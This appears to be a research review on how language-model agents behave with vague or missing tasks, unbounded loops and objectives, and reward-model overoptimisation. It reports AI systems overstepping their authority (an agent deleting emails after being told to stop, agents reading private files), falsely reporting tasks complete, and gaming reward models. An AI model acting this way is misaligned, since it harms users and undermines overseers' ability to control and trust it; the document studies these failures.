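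In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to 10 attempts at 32 programming problems that models had often failed. After each failure, the model saw an error message or a failed test, along with the original task and all its earlier attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the problems on its first try, but solved 69% within 10 attempts in a preliminary run.

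Feedback tended to help more when it located the fault more precisely. After an error that stopped a Java program from compiling, the next version passed more tests 88% of the time. The figure was about 34% after a wrong output and about 20% after a program ran too slowly. For slow programs, the message included an instruction to make the algorithm faster but didn't identify which part was slow. Some errors are also harder to fix than others. Zhang and Kothari did not test 10 fresh attempts without feedback, so part of the overall gain may come from having more tries.

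Comments from real users help too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took complaints from recorded conversations and had models revise the original answers with or without seeing the complaints. Seeing them raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These figures are approximate, because the model that judged whether a problem was resolved agreed only weakly with a human check. In a cleaner test with planted errors, comments raised the rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

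The results without comments show that a general request to improve an answer can work when a capable model has the original question and can find the fault itself. But a developer might not notice the extra benefit of the comments. On the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem. When a stronger Gemini model judged which of the two revisions was better, it chose the corrected one only 34% of the time for revisions by Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the time for revisions by Qwen.

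### Requests to think longer

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a user or developer can ask it to continue without saying what it has missed. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a simple way to force the model to continue. Whenever the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces the marker with the word "Wait", whether the reasoning so far is right or wrong.

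Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tried this on three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In one test on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The other models and problem sets showed the same rise and fall.

They explain this by supposing that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified example, answers are points on a line, the model's answers cluster around one point and the reward peaks at another. If the two points are a distance d apart, and the answers and the reward have variances σ² and s², then

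average reward = exp(−d²/(2(σ² + s²))) / √(2π(σ² + s²))

The average reward is largest when σ² + s² = d², where σ is the standard deviation of the model's answers. With d = 3 and s = 1, the average reward is 0.004 if the model always gives the same answer, 0.081 if σ = 2.8, and 0.038 if σ = 10. Some variation lets a model that is usually wrong reach the right answer sometimes, but too much scatters its answers too widely. If the model is close to the right answer, any variation lowers the average reward.

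Ghosal and colleagues found that the smallest model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait", although this does not prove that the variation caused the decline. A model may also reach the right answer, fail to confirm it and switch to another answer, as *Thinking Long, but Short* reports. Each added "Wait" gives it another opportunity to do so.

Long reasoning can also be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. A model that starts with the right approach may finish quickly, while one that makes an early mistake may write a great deal as it tries to recover. Comparing naturally short and long answers can't show which explanation is right. The "Wait" experiment is better evidence because the researchers lengthened the reasoning themselves. Dividing the same number of tokens among several independent attempts and taking the most common answer gave better results than lengthening a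 single attempt.

The accuracy of larger models with built-in settings for reasoning effort has tended to level off instead. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions. At higher effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On questions that required several facts, GPT-5 improved by 3% to 5% between low and medium effort but gained nothing more at high effort, while GPT-5 mini gave more false answers as it reasoned for longer. Too little reasoning could also reduce accuracy. Raising the limit for two Gemini 2.5 models from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved their accuracy on one set of questions by more than 6%.

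## Language-model agents that act without a usable task

A language-model agent can be left without a usable task because its instructions arrive garbled or its operator starts it without choosing one. It then has less to work from than a model asked to "make it better", which at least has a draft. Its list of possible actions and its record of what it has done so far may still be enough to keep it working.

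### Replacing the task with "xxxx"

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 moments from recorded runs in three text-based simulations. In ALFWorld an agent moves objects around a house, in ScienceWorld it does simple science experiments, and in WebShop it buys products online. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept the earlier actions and their results, but removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which might have mentioned the task. They used scripts to check that no copy of the task remained. They instructed the model to think and then either take one action or ask the user a question.

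Five models responded ten times at each moment. This is how often they acted:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

In the remaining responses, the model asked for the task or wrote something that the researchers could not classify.

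In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted far more often when the record suggested an obvious next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe would obviously open the safe next, while one that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to go. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 1,037 of 1,040 responses when there was an obvious next step and in 101 of 350 when there wasn't. The corresponding rates were 60% and 2% in ScienceWorld, but 100% and 89% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B showed little difference even in ALFWorld, where it acted 95% of the time without an obvious next step.

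Carrying on is sometimes reasonable. The agent in the recorded run knew its task, so if it carried a phone to a safe, the user probably wanted the phone in the safe. But a wrong guess does more harm when the action is hard to undo. In one WebShop response, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, but that it must have selected grey for a reason, and it bought the curtains.

That response was typical of some models. DeepSeek took 960 actions in WebShop and acknowledged in 920 of them that the task was missing or unclear. A GPT-5.4 judge classified all 920 as depending on details the model did not have. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the problem in fewer than 3% of its actions, but that may only reflect how little it wrote. It typically returned about 100 characters of analysis, compared with about 3,000 for DeepSeek.

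Liu and colleagues also ran whole episodes with damaged task descriptions. The agents could ask for the original, but in 82% of 2,250 episodes they asked nothing. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol never asked, but a damaged description such as "kettle shelf" still contained most of what it needed, and it succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with 95% with the full task description. In ScienceWorld, the damage could turn a rule about when to use the red box or the green box into one that mentioned only "the box", and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84% to 52%. It failed 62 episodes that it had passed with the full description, and in 59 of them it had not asked a question.

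### How fine-tuning can weaken the role of the task

Developers often train agents to imitate recorded runs, and a model can learn to predict the recorded actions without using the task. Suppose a run ends with a purchase. The model could predict the purchase from how well the product matches the user's request, or from the fact that the agent has selected every option on the page. Both methods fit the recording, so such demonstrations are under-specified feedback, like a reward that fits several goals equally well.

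Liu and colleagues looked for this effect while fine-tuning seven models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. Over 800 training steps, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the latest observation rose, although every training prompt included the full task.

Attention is indirect evidence, because later tokens can carry information about the task. The researchers also gave the models a new task that made the recorded action wrong, such as asking for a red product when the agent in the recording had chosen blue. In ALFWorld, Ministral-8B repeated the recorded action in 6% of responses before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 0.6% to 14.3%, and it rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. Part of this increase may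 come from learning the usual moves, since before fine-tuning the models might not have chosen the recorded action under the original task either.

Training a model to restate the task before each action did not solve the problem. One such model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

The proposed remedy is a penalty called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood. The negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the model finds a recorded response. The method calculates it once with the original task and once with a similar but different one, then takes the ratio:

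ρ = surprise with the different task / surprise with the original task

If the model ignores the task, ρ is 1. The penalty applies when ρ falls below ρ₀, its value for the same example before fine-tuning:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

Suppose the surprise values start at 1.5 and 1.0, so ρ₀ is 1.5. If training reduces them to 0.22 and 0.20, the model predicts the response much better, but ρ falls to 1.1 and the penalty is 0.09. If they fall to 0.40 and 0.20 instead, ρ is 2 and there is no penalty.

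On kinds of task absent from the training data, the penalty raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models also repeated unsuitable recorded actions less often. When the different task was chosen at random, success stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated task. A version for reinforcement learning raised the success of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 12.7 points in ALFWorld and by about 4 points in each of the other simulations. These tests show that a model can learn to follow its task more closely, which is a different skill from noticing that it has none.

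### Agents left to do what they want

An agent that reads "xxxx" in the middle of a job can continue the job, but the agents in Szeider's (2025) *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* had no job to continue. Each agent's system prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent worked in cycles, and its last message in each cycle became a note to itself for the next. It could store memories, but its only way to affect the outside world was to send messages to a human operator, who mostly just replied.

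Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run, and sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents built projects, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and some wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
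| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent read about ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a program to test the idea but had no way to run it, and spent its last cycle working through the code in text, where it found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by reading its own notes, then came up with a less specific prediction. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

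Sonnet sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, and o3 sent 0.7. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

The runs suggest that a model falls back on habits from training when it has no task, much as random rewards strengthened whatever a model already tended to do. But the setup was not entirely neutral, because the system prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. In the Gemini run, the operator also told the agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate. Where Szeider reported a sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, it was at or close to zero. Low temperatures make repeated runs more alike, so three matching runs are weaker evidence of a fixed tendency than they appear. The agents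 also had very few real tools, so the fact that they didn't try to gain capabilities is weak evidence of how agents with access to such tools would behave.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave their agent an explicit step for inventing a task. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than Szeider's, and could read and write files. When it chose its own tasks over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to check for square numbers. These are common programming exercises, and the researchers attribute the choices to the model's training data.

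The agent carried out its own tasks well but chose them poorly. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. Sometimes it finished a task without recording it, and set itself the same task in the next run. Saving the task, the actions and the outcome together gave the most varied results. A user could steer the agent towards something new, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. The study didn't measure how often each of these things happened, but it suggests that an agent with no assigned task needs a record of what it has already tried. Without one, it may keep repeating itself even if it reasons well about each task.

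### Loops that nothing stops

Szeider's agents could not end a run by deciding that they had nothing to do, because the program called the model again after every cycle. They stopped only because the experiment limited them to ten cycles. A missing task and a missing stopping condition are therefore separate problems. An agent told to correct one entry in a ledger has a clear task, but it can run indefinitely if the correction keeps failing and nothing limits the number of attempts.

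In an infinite agentic loop, model outputs or tool results keep triggering costly actions without an effective limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* also counts loops that only keep adding to the program's stored data, such as the conversation. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, because the model might never produce that output.

For example, when the model in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty reply, the program adds a prompt for a real output and calls the model again, with no maximum number of retries. Each retry lengthens the conversation that the model has to process. In other cases, a limit exists but applies to the wrong part of the program. For instance, a cap on the turns in one conversation does not stop an outer loop from starting new ones.

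Researchers searched 6,549 public repositories of Python agent code with a static analyser, which does not run the code. The analyser found 340 candidate loops, a language model reduced these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Of the 68, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. Popular agent frameworks provide such limits, but developers had left them out, disabled them or put them in the wrong place.

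Fewer than 1% of the repositories had a confirmed case of a program that could loop for ever. The true share is higher, because the analyser covered only eight frameworks and missed seven loops that other methods found. The survey did not measure how often these programs do loop for ever.

The survey also left out agents that keep working within a limit without making progress. The analyser can confirm that a program limited to 500 steps will end, even if the agent spends all 500 on the same failing command. To detect the problem, a monitor would have to judge whether the results of each step bring the task closer to completion. Those results don't exist until the program runs, and the judgement depends on what the task is.

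### Retry loops and false reports of progress

In one study of long scientific tasks, agents' lowest-scoring attempts were more likely than average to involve unproductive repetition. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) asked agents based on 13 models to redo the analyses of 20 published biology studies from the raw data. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the longest ran for 24 hours. A language model labelled what had gone wrong in each attempt. Repetitive retry loops were 2.2 times as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among all attempts, and none of the 65 best attempts contained one.

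Stopping too early was about as strongly linked to failure as retrying was. It was twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts and occurred in only one of the best 65. So a tighter limit on steps might prevent some failures and cause others. The labels also can't show that retrying caused the low scores, since an agent that can't install the software it needs may retry because it is already failing.

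As described earlier, models often mislabel their own progress, so a harness cannot rely on asking the model how far it has got. Wang and colleagues also analysed which wrong labels models chose in the middle of a task. For the five models that did worst at this point, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage before the agent had changed anything, and the rest marked the task as complete.

In a scripted test of nine models, researchers kept the task the same but took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves.

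A further test compared two harnesses. One used a progress marker in the model's messages to decide when to stop, and the other stopped when the model made no tool call. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with the marker. That harness ended 22.7% of runs because the model had left the marker out, and only 1.6% because the model had declared completion too soon. The extra instructions about the marker may also have affected how the models worked.

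### Agents that go beyond their authority in 2026

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a Google security report, in which an agent retried a failed correction without limit. The agent reconciled anomalies in a financial company's accounts and could change its billing databases directly. When it met a corrupted empty value, the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. The calls cost a little over $3 each on average, so a limit of 50 attempts would have kept the bill below $200.

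The agent in that case had a clear task but no effective limit, whereas in another incident the user had stated one. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without approval. According to her posts, quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The same workflow had behaved well on a smaller test inbox. The instruction to wait may have been lost when the agent condensed a long conversation to fit the model's memory, according to one suggested explanation. The agent later replied that it remembered the instruction, but that reply can't show whether the instruction was in the model's memory during the deletions.

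Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authority. They turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks in a simulated environment, each of which the agent could finish without exceeding its authority. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. Posting a reply from the user's account counts as unauthorised, even if the agent also finds the right fix.

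Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of them, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Configurations that completed more tasks were no more or less likely to act without authorisation.

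The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. It may also be too low for these tasks, since they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance.

Most of the overstepping happened without an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the environment contained malicious instructions. Models may have been trained more to resist malicious instructions than to avoid ordinary overstepping, such as doing a little more than the user asked.

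In some runs, the agent both overreached and failed to stop. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs, usually without finishing the task. In one run, the user wanted a quarterly sales or budget target that was somewhere in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the running processes, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, and was still looking when it ran out of steps.

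Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But they did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so agents may simply have asked more often in runs where they were already more cautious. The simulated user always replied and always refused unauthorised proposals, which a busy person might not do.

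## Goals with no upper limit and no best time to stop

Some goals have no best time to stop, even if the goal is clear and the agent compares its options correctly at every step. A 35-step limit ends an agent's run, but it doesn't determine when the agent should have stopped.

The philosopher John Pollock described such a case in 1983, in a puzzle that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Ordinary wine eventually goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves for ever. When should its owner drink it? Suppose the wine is worth 0 points now and gains 1 point a year. Whatever year the owner picks, the next year is better. An owner who decides afresh each year whether to drink now or next year will therefore always wait. That owner never opens the bottle and gets nothing from it, which is worse than opening it in any year after the first.

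Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* describes an agent that makes the largest possible profit on each of an infinite series of transactions and ends up worse off than one that always makes the smallest. In an example with numbered coins, an agent can either take one coin to keep at each transaction, or take ten and hand back the lowest-numbered coin it holds. An agent that always takes ten gains nine coins each time, but it returns coin 1 at the first transaction, coin 2 at the second and so on, so after the whole series it has no coins left. An agent that always takes one ends up with infinitely many.

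The procrastination paradox looks similar but has a different cause. An endless line of agents take turns at a button. Each agent earns 1 point if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have a proof that someone after it will, so the first leaves it alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, and nobody presses it.

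According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the flaw is that each agent uses a logical system that assumes the next agent's system is sound. Each proof depends on the next one and never on an actual press. If the line were finite, the last agent would have nobody to rely on and would press the button. These agents, unlike the wine's owner, have a best choice, since pressing the button at once earns the full point. The problem therefore comes from how the agents trust one another, and not from the goal as it does in the wine puzzle.

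### Discounting, deadlines and caps

Discounting can give the wine a best opening time. With γ = 0.9 per year, opening the bottle in year t is worth 0.9ᵗ × t today. Waiting one more year multiplies this value by 0.9(t + 1)/t, which is above 1 before year 9, exactly 1 in year 9 and below 1 afterwards, so years 9 and 10 are equally good, at about 3.5 points. With γ = 0.99, the best years are 99 and 100. The best time depends heavily on γ, which a developer may have chosen for other reasons, such as to stabilise training. If the wine improves fast enough, discounting does not produce a best time at all. If its value grew by 20% a year, the discounted value at γ = 0.9 would still grow by 8% a year, and the owner would wait for ever.

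A constant risk of losing the bottle has the same effect. If the cellar has a 10% chance of flooding each year, the expected values are the same as with γ = 0.9. The flood risk has the advantage of describing something real, but making the cellar safer would give the owner a reason to wait longer.

With a deadline in year 50, the best time to open the wine is year 50, just as an agent with a survival bonus waits until its last step to leave. Someone has to choose the deadline, and the owner gains a point for every year it can be postponed.

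An upper bound on the wine's value does not by itself create a best time to open it. Suppose the wine is worth 1 − 1/(t + 1) after t years, which is 0.5 after one year, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after 99. The value keeps rising without ever reaching 1, so waiting another year always helps a little. If the wine instead stops improving in year 20, at 20 points, every year from then on is equally good, and the owner still needs a slight preference for drinking sooner to choose year 20 over year 2,000. If better wine really would be worth more, the cap also undervalues it, because a 200-point wine counts the same as a 20-point one.

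### Incomplete objectives and shared resources

Pursuing a goal without limit can do more harm if the goal leaves out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but all the attributes use shared resources. Once those resources are fully used, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

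Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could score better by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, so it would not have settled on that state.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts or videos, which a two-attribute version can illustrate. The operator cares equally about revenue and the well-being of the community, but the objective mentions only revenue. The resource limit is

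revenue²/10 + well-being ≤ 10

Each extra unit of revenue costs more well-being than the last:

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The total is highest when revenue is 5. Beyond that, the operator loses more well-being than it gains in revenue, but the system's score keeps rising. The objective is mis-specified because, taken literally, it ranks the last row as the best.

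The outcome depends on how low well-being can fall. If it could never fall below 5, the system would stop at a revenue of about 7.1 and a total of 12.1, which is better than where it started. The second theorem therefore requires that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the total below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the first condition fails, there is an incomplete objective that a robot can optimise without this guaranteed loss.

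The first condition can fail if the exchange rate between the attributes never worsens. Suppose the limit were revenue + well-being ≤ 10, and the operator valued revenue twice as much as well-being. Moving a unit from well-being to revenue would then always increase the total value to the operator. The theorem also assumes that every attribute competes for resources and that the robot optimises without end. In practice, a recommender may be unable to affect some things people care about, and its operator may switch it off.

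Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies follow from these assumptions. If the robot must leave unmentioned attributes unchanged, any increase in its score is a real gain, but somebody then has to make it protect attributes that nobody has listed. The person could instead revise the objective regularly. In the example, a person who watched both attributes would stop the robot when revenue reached 5. This works only if the robot is slow enough for the person to react and doesn't waste resources. Otherwise it could destroy much of the well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check.

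### How far to optimise a reward model

A reward model's score has no upper limit to show a developer when to stop, and it only approximates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises such a score too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices.

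In one set of experiments, they used best-of-n sampling, with the smaller model's score deciding which of the n answers to keep. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the selected ones move from the language model's usual output. They measured this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0 for one answer, 1.4 for ten and about 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed the formula

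gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). True quality peaks there, at a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level when d is twice as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
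| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers takes about 150 times as much work as choosing from 147, and the result is worse. The smaller model's score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

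Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A bias towards long answers could cause such a decline. Random error in the scores can't explain it. If each score were true quality plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, true quality would keep rising by half as much as the score.

Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, so no single safe distance applies to both methods. Larger reward models had a smaller β and allowed more optimisation before quality fell. A penalty for moving away from the original language model stopped the process earlier but did not improve the true quality at any given distance. The formulas describe how well a small reward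 model imitates a large one, but they leave out another important source of error, which is how well the large one represents people.

### Later work on overoptimisation

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence doesn't favour one exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

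Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but could not describe the relationship neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified problem, which is to pick the best of many random values using only comparisons between pairs. If K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

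√(the smaller of K and log M)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to show which unusual answers are good. The formula's upper bound levels off, which explains why the gains end but not why quality can then decline.

They tested how peak quality depends on M, the number of comparisons, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for the human. For a smaller reward model of 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The results for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters favoured the square root more clearly when the comparisons had no errors. If the peak gain were exactly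 proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase it by only 41%. More data would therefore raise the point at which a developer should stop, but very slowly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion about objectives that judge only outcomes and never change. In their simplest case, outcomes are either safe or unsafe, and even a very capable agent can reach any particular outcome only with probability p. The objective must therefore rank enough safe outcomes that at least one will probably be within reach. They prove that the designer must supply at least

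(1/p) × D bits of information

where D measures how far the required share of safe results exceeds the share that an arbitrary objective would produce. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants a safe result half the time, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. If p is one in a billion, the figure is 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more.

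The proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other, but people usually judge similar outcomes similarly. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that have the same value, and argue that p could still be tiny. Their argument, however, assumes that an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group can't reach any other outcome in it. That is hard to accept for a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running", which an agent could achieve in many ways.

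A theorem called Goldilocks' Law shows that an agent can benefit from even a little information about what people want if it optimises weakly enough. The theorem establishes that a suitable objective and strength of optimisation exist under a mild condition, but not how to find them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that weaker optimisation restricts everything the agent plans and does, which reduces performance too much for the protection it gives. The paper also considers training agents to ignore distant consequences, which can prevent some multi-step reward hacking but also reduces performance.

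### Language models that ignored an upper limit

A designer can also write the limit into the goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would respect such limits over long runs. Each model ran ten times in each of four simple 100-step simulations. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and answered with only a number or a pair of numbers.

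In the first simulation, the models harvested a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left. Claude tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 at the end, with the resource at its maximum of 20, although under the growth rule it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the supply.

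In the second simulation, the model had to keep one quantity near a target despite random changes. Both models mostly managed this. The third used two such quantities, each with a target of 100 and a permitted range of 10 on either side. The models often behaved well at first, then kept increasing one quantity after it had passed the top of its range. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps and ended 227 above one of the targets. In another, it made almost every addition 5 larger than the last. By step 99 it was adding 325 at once, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. Each unit added earned 1 point, but each unit above the target lost 10, so that step earned 325 points and lost about 110,000.

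The fourth simulation had two quantities that could grow without limit, but each extra unit brought a smaller reward than the last. The model could add 10 units per step and lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude had almost equalised them by step 7, at 149 and 151. From step 11 it added all 10 units to the first quantity at each step, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its harvest earned about 254 points over the run, while an even split would have earned 337. By the end, it was also losing 460 points per step for the imbalance. A hint about balancing in the instructions helped but did not prevent the failures.

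Unlike in the examples of reward hacking, the runaway behaviour here lowered the model's score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied patterns in their earlier answers or defaulted to treating more as better. The run in which the model added 5 more each time fits both explanations, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

The results are weak evidence about newer models. Both tested models date from 2024 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, whereas a current reasoning model could check each quantity against its target first. Some runs finished without obvious problems, and the paper gives examples of failures but not their overall rate. Newer agents sometimes repeat themselves unproductively, as the retry loops in long biology analyses showed, but repeating a failed command is different from pushing a quantity past its limit.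 A developer could inexpensively run the simulations on a current model before giving it a similar job. Until someone does, the results show only that some language models can understand an upper limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then ignore it.

### Satisficing, quantilisation and target ranges

A satisficer looks for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. The owner of the EverBetter Wine could decide that 20 points was enough and open the bottle in year 20. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. By contrast, an agent that maximises a utility capped at ten paperclips can always gain a little by counting them again to be more certain.

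The main objection to satisficing is that a satisficer may choose an extreme plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *New paper* (2015) that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising can be an effective way to reach a threshold. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible will almost certainly make at least ten. The threshold rules out plans that achieve too little, but the agent can choose any of the others. Satisficing is under-specified in this respect, and the choice may depend on the agent's training or the order in which it considers its options.

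Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI, makes that open choice at random. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. A 0.1-quantiliser ranks these actions by the stated objective and picks at random from the best 10%, using the same relative weights. A 1-quantiliser imitates the person, and a quantiliser with a very small fraction comes close to maximising the objective.

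This limits the harm from costs that the objective leaves out. If the fraction is q, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. As long as costs are never negative, the expected cost can therefore rise by at most the same factor:

expected cost of quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of base distribution

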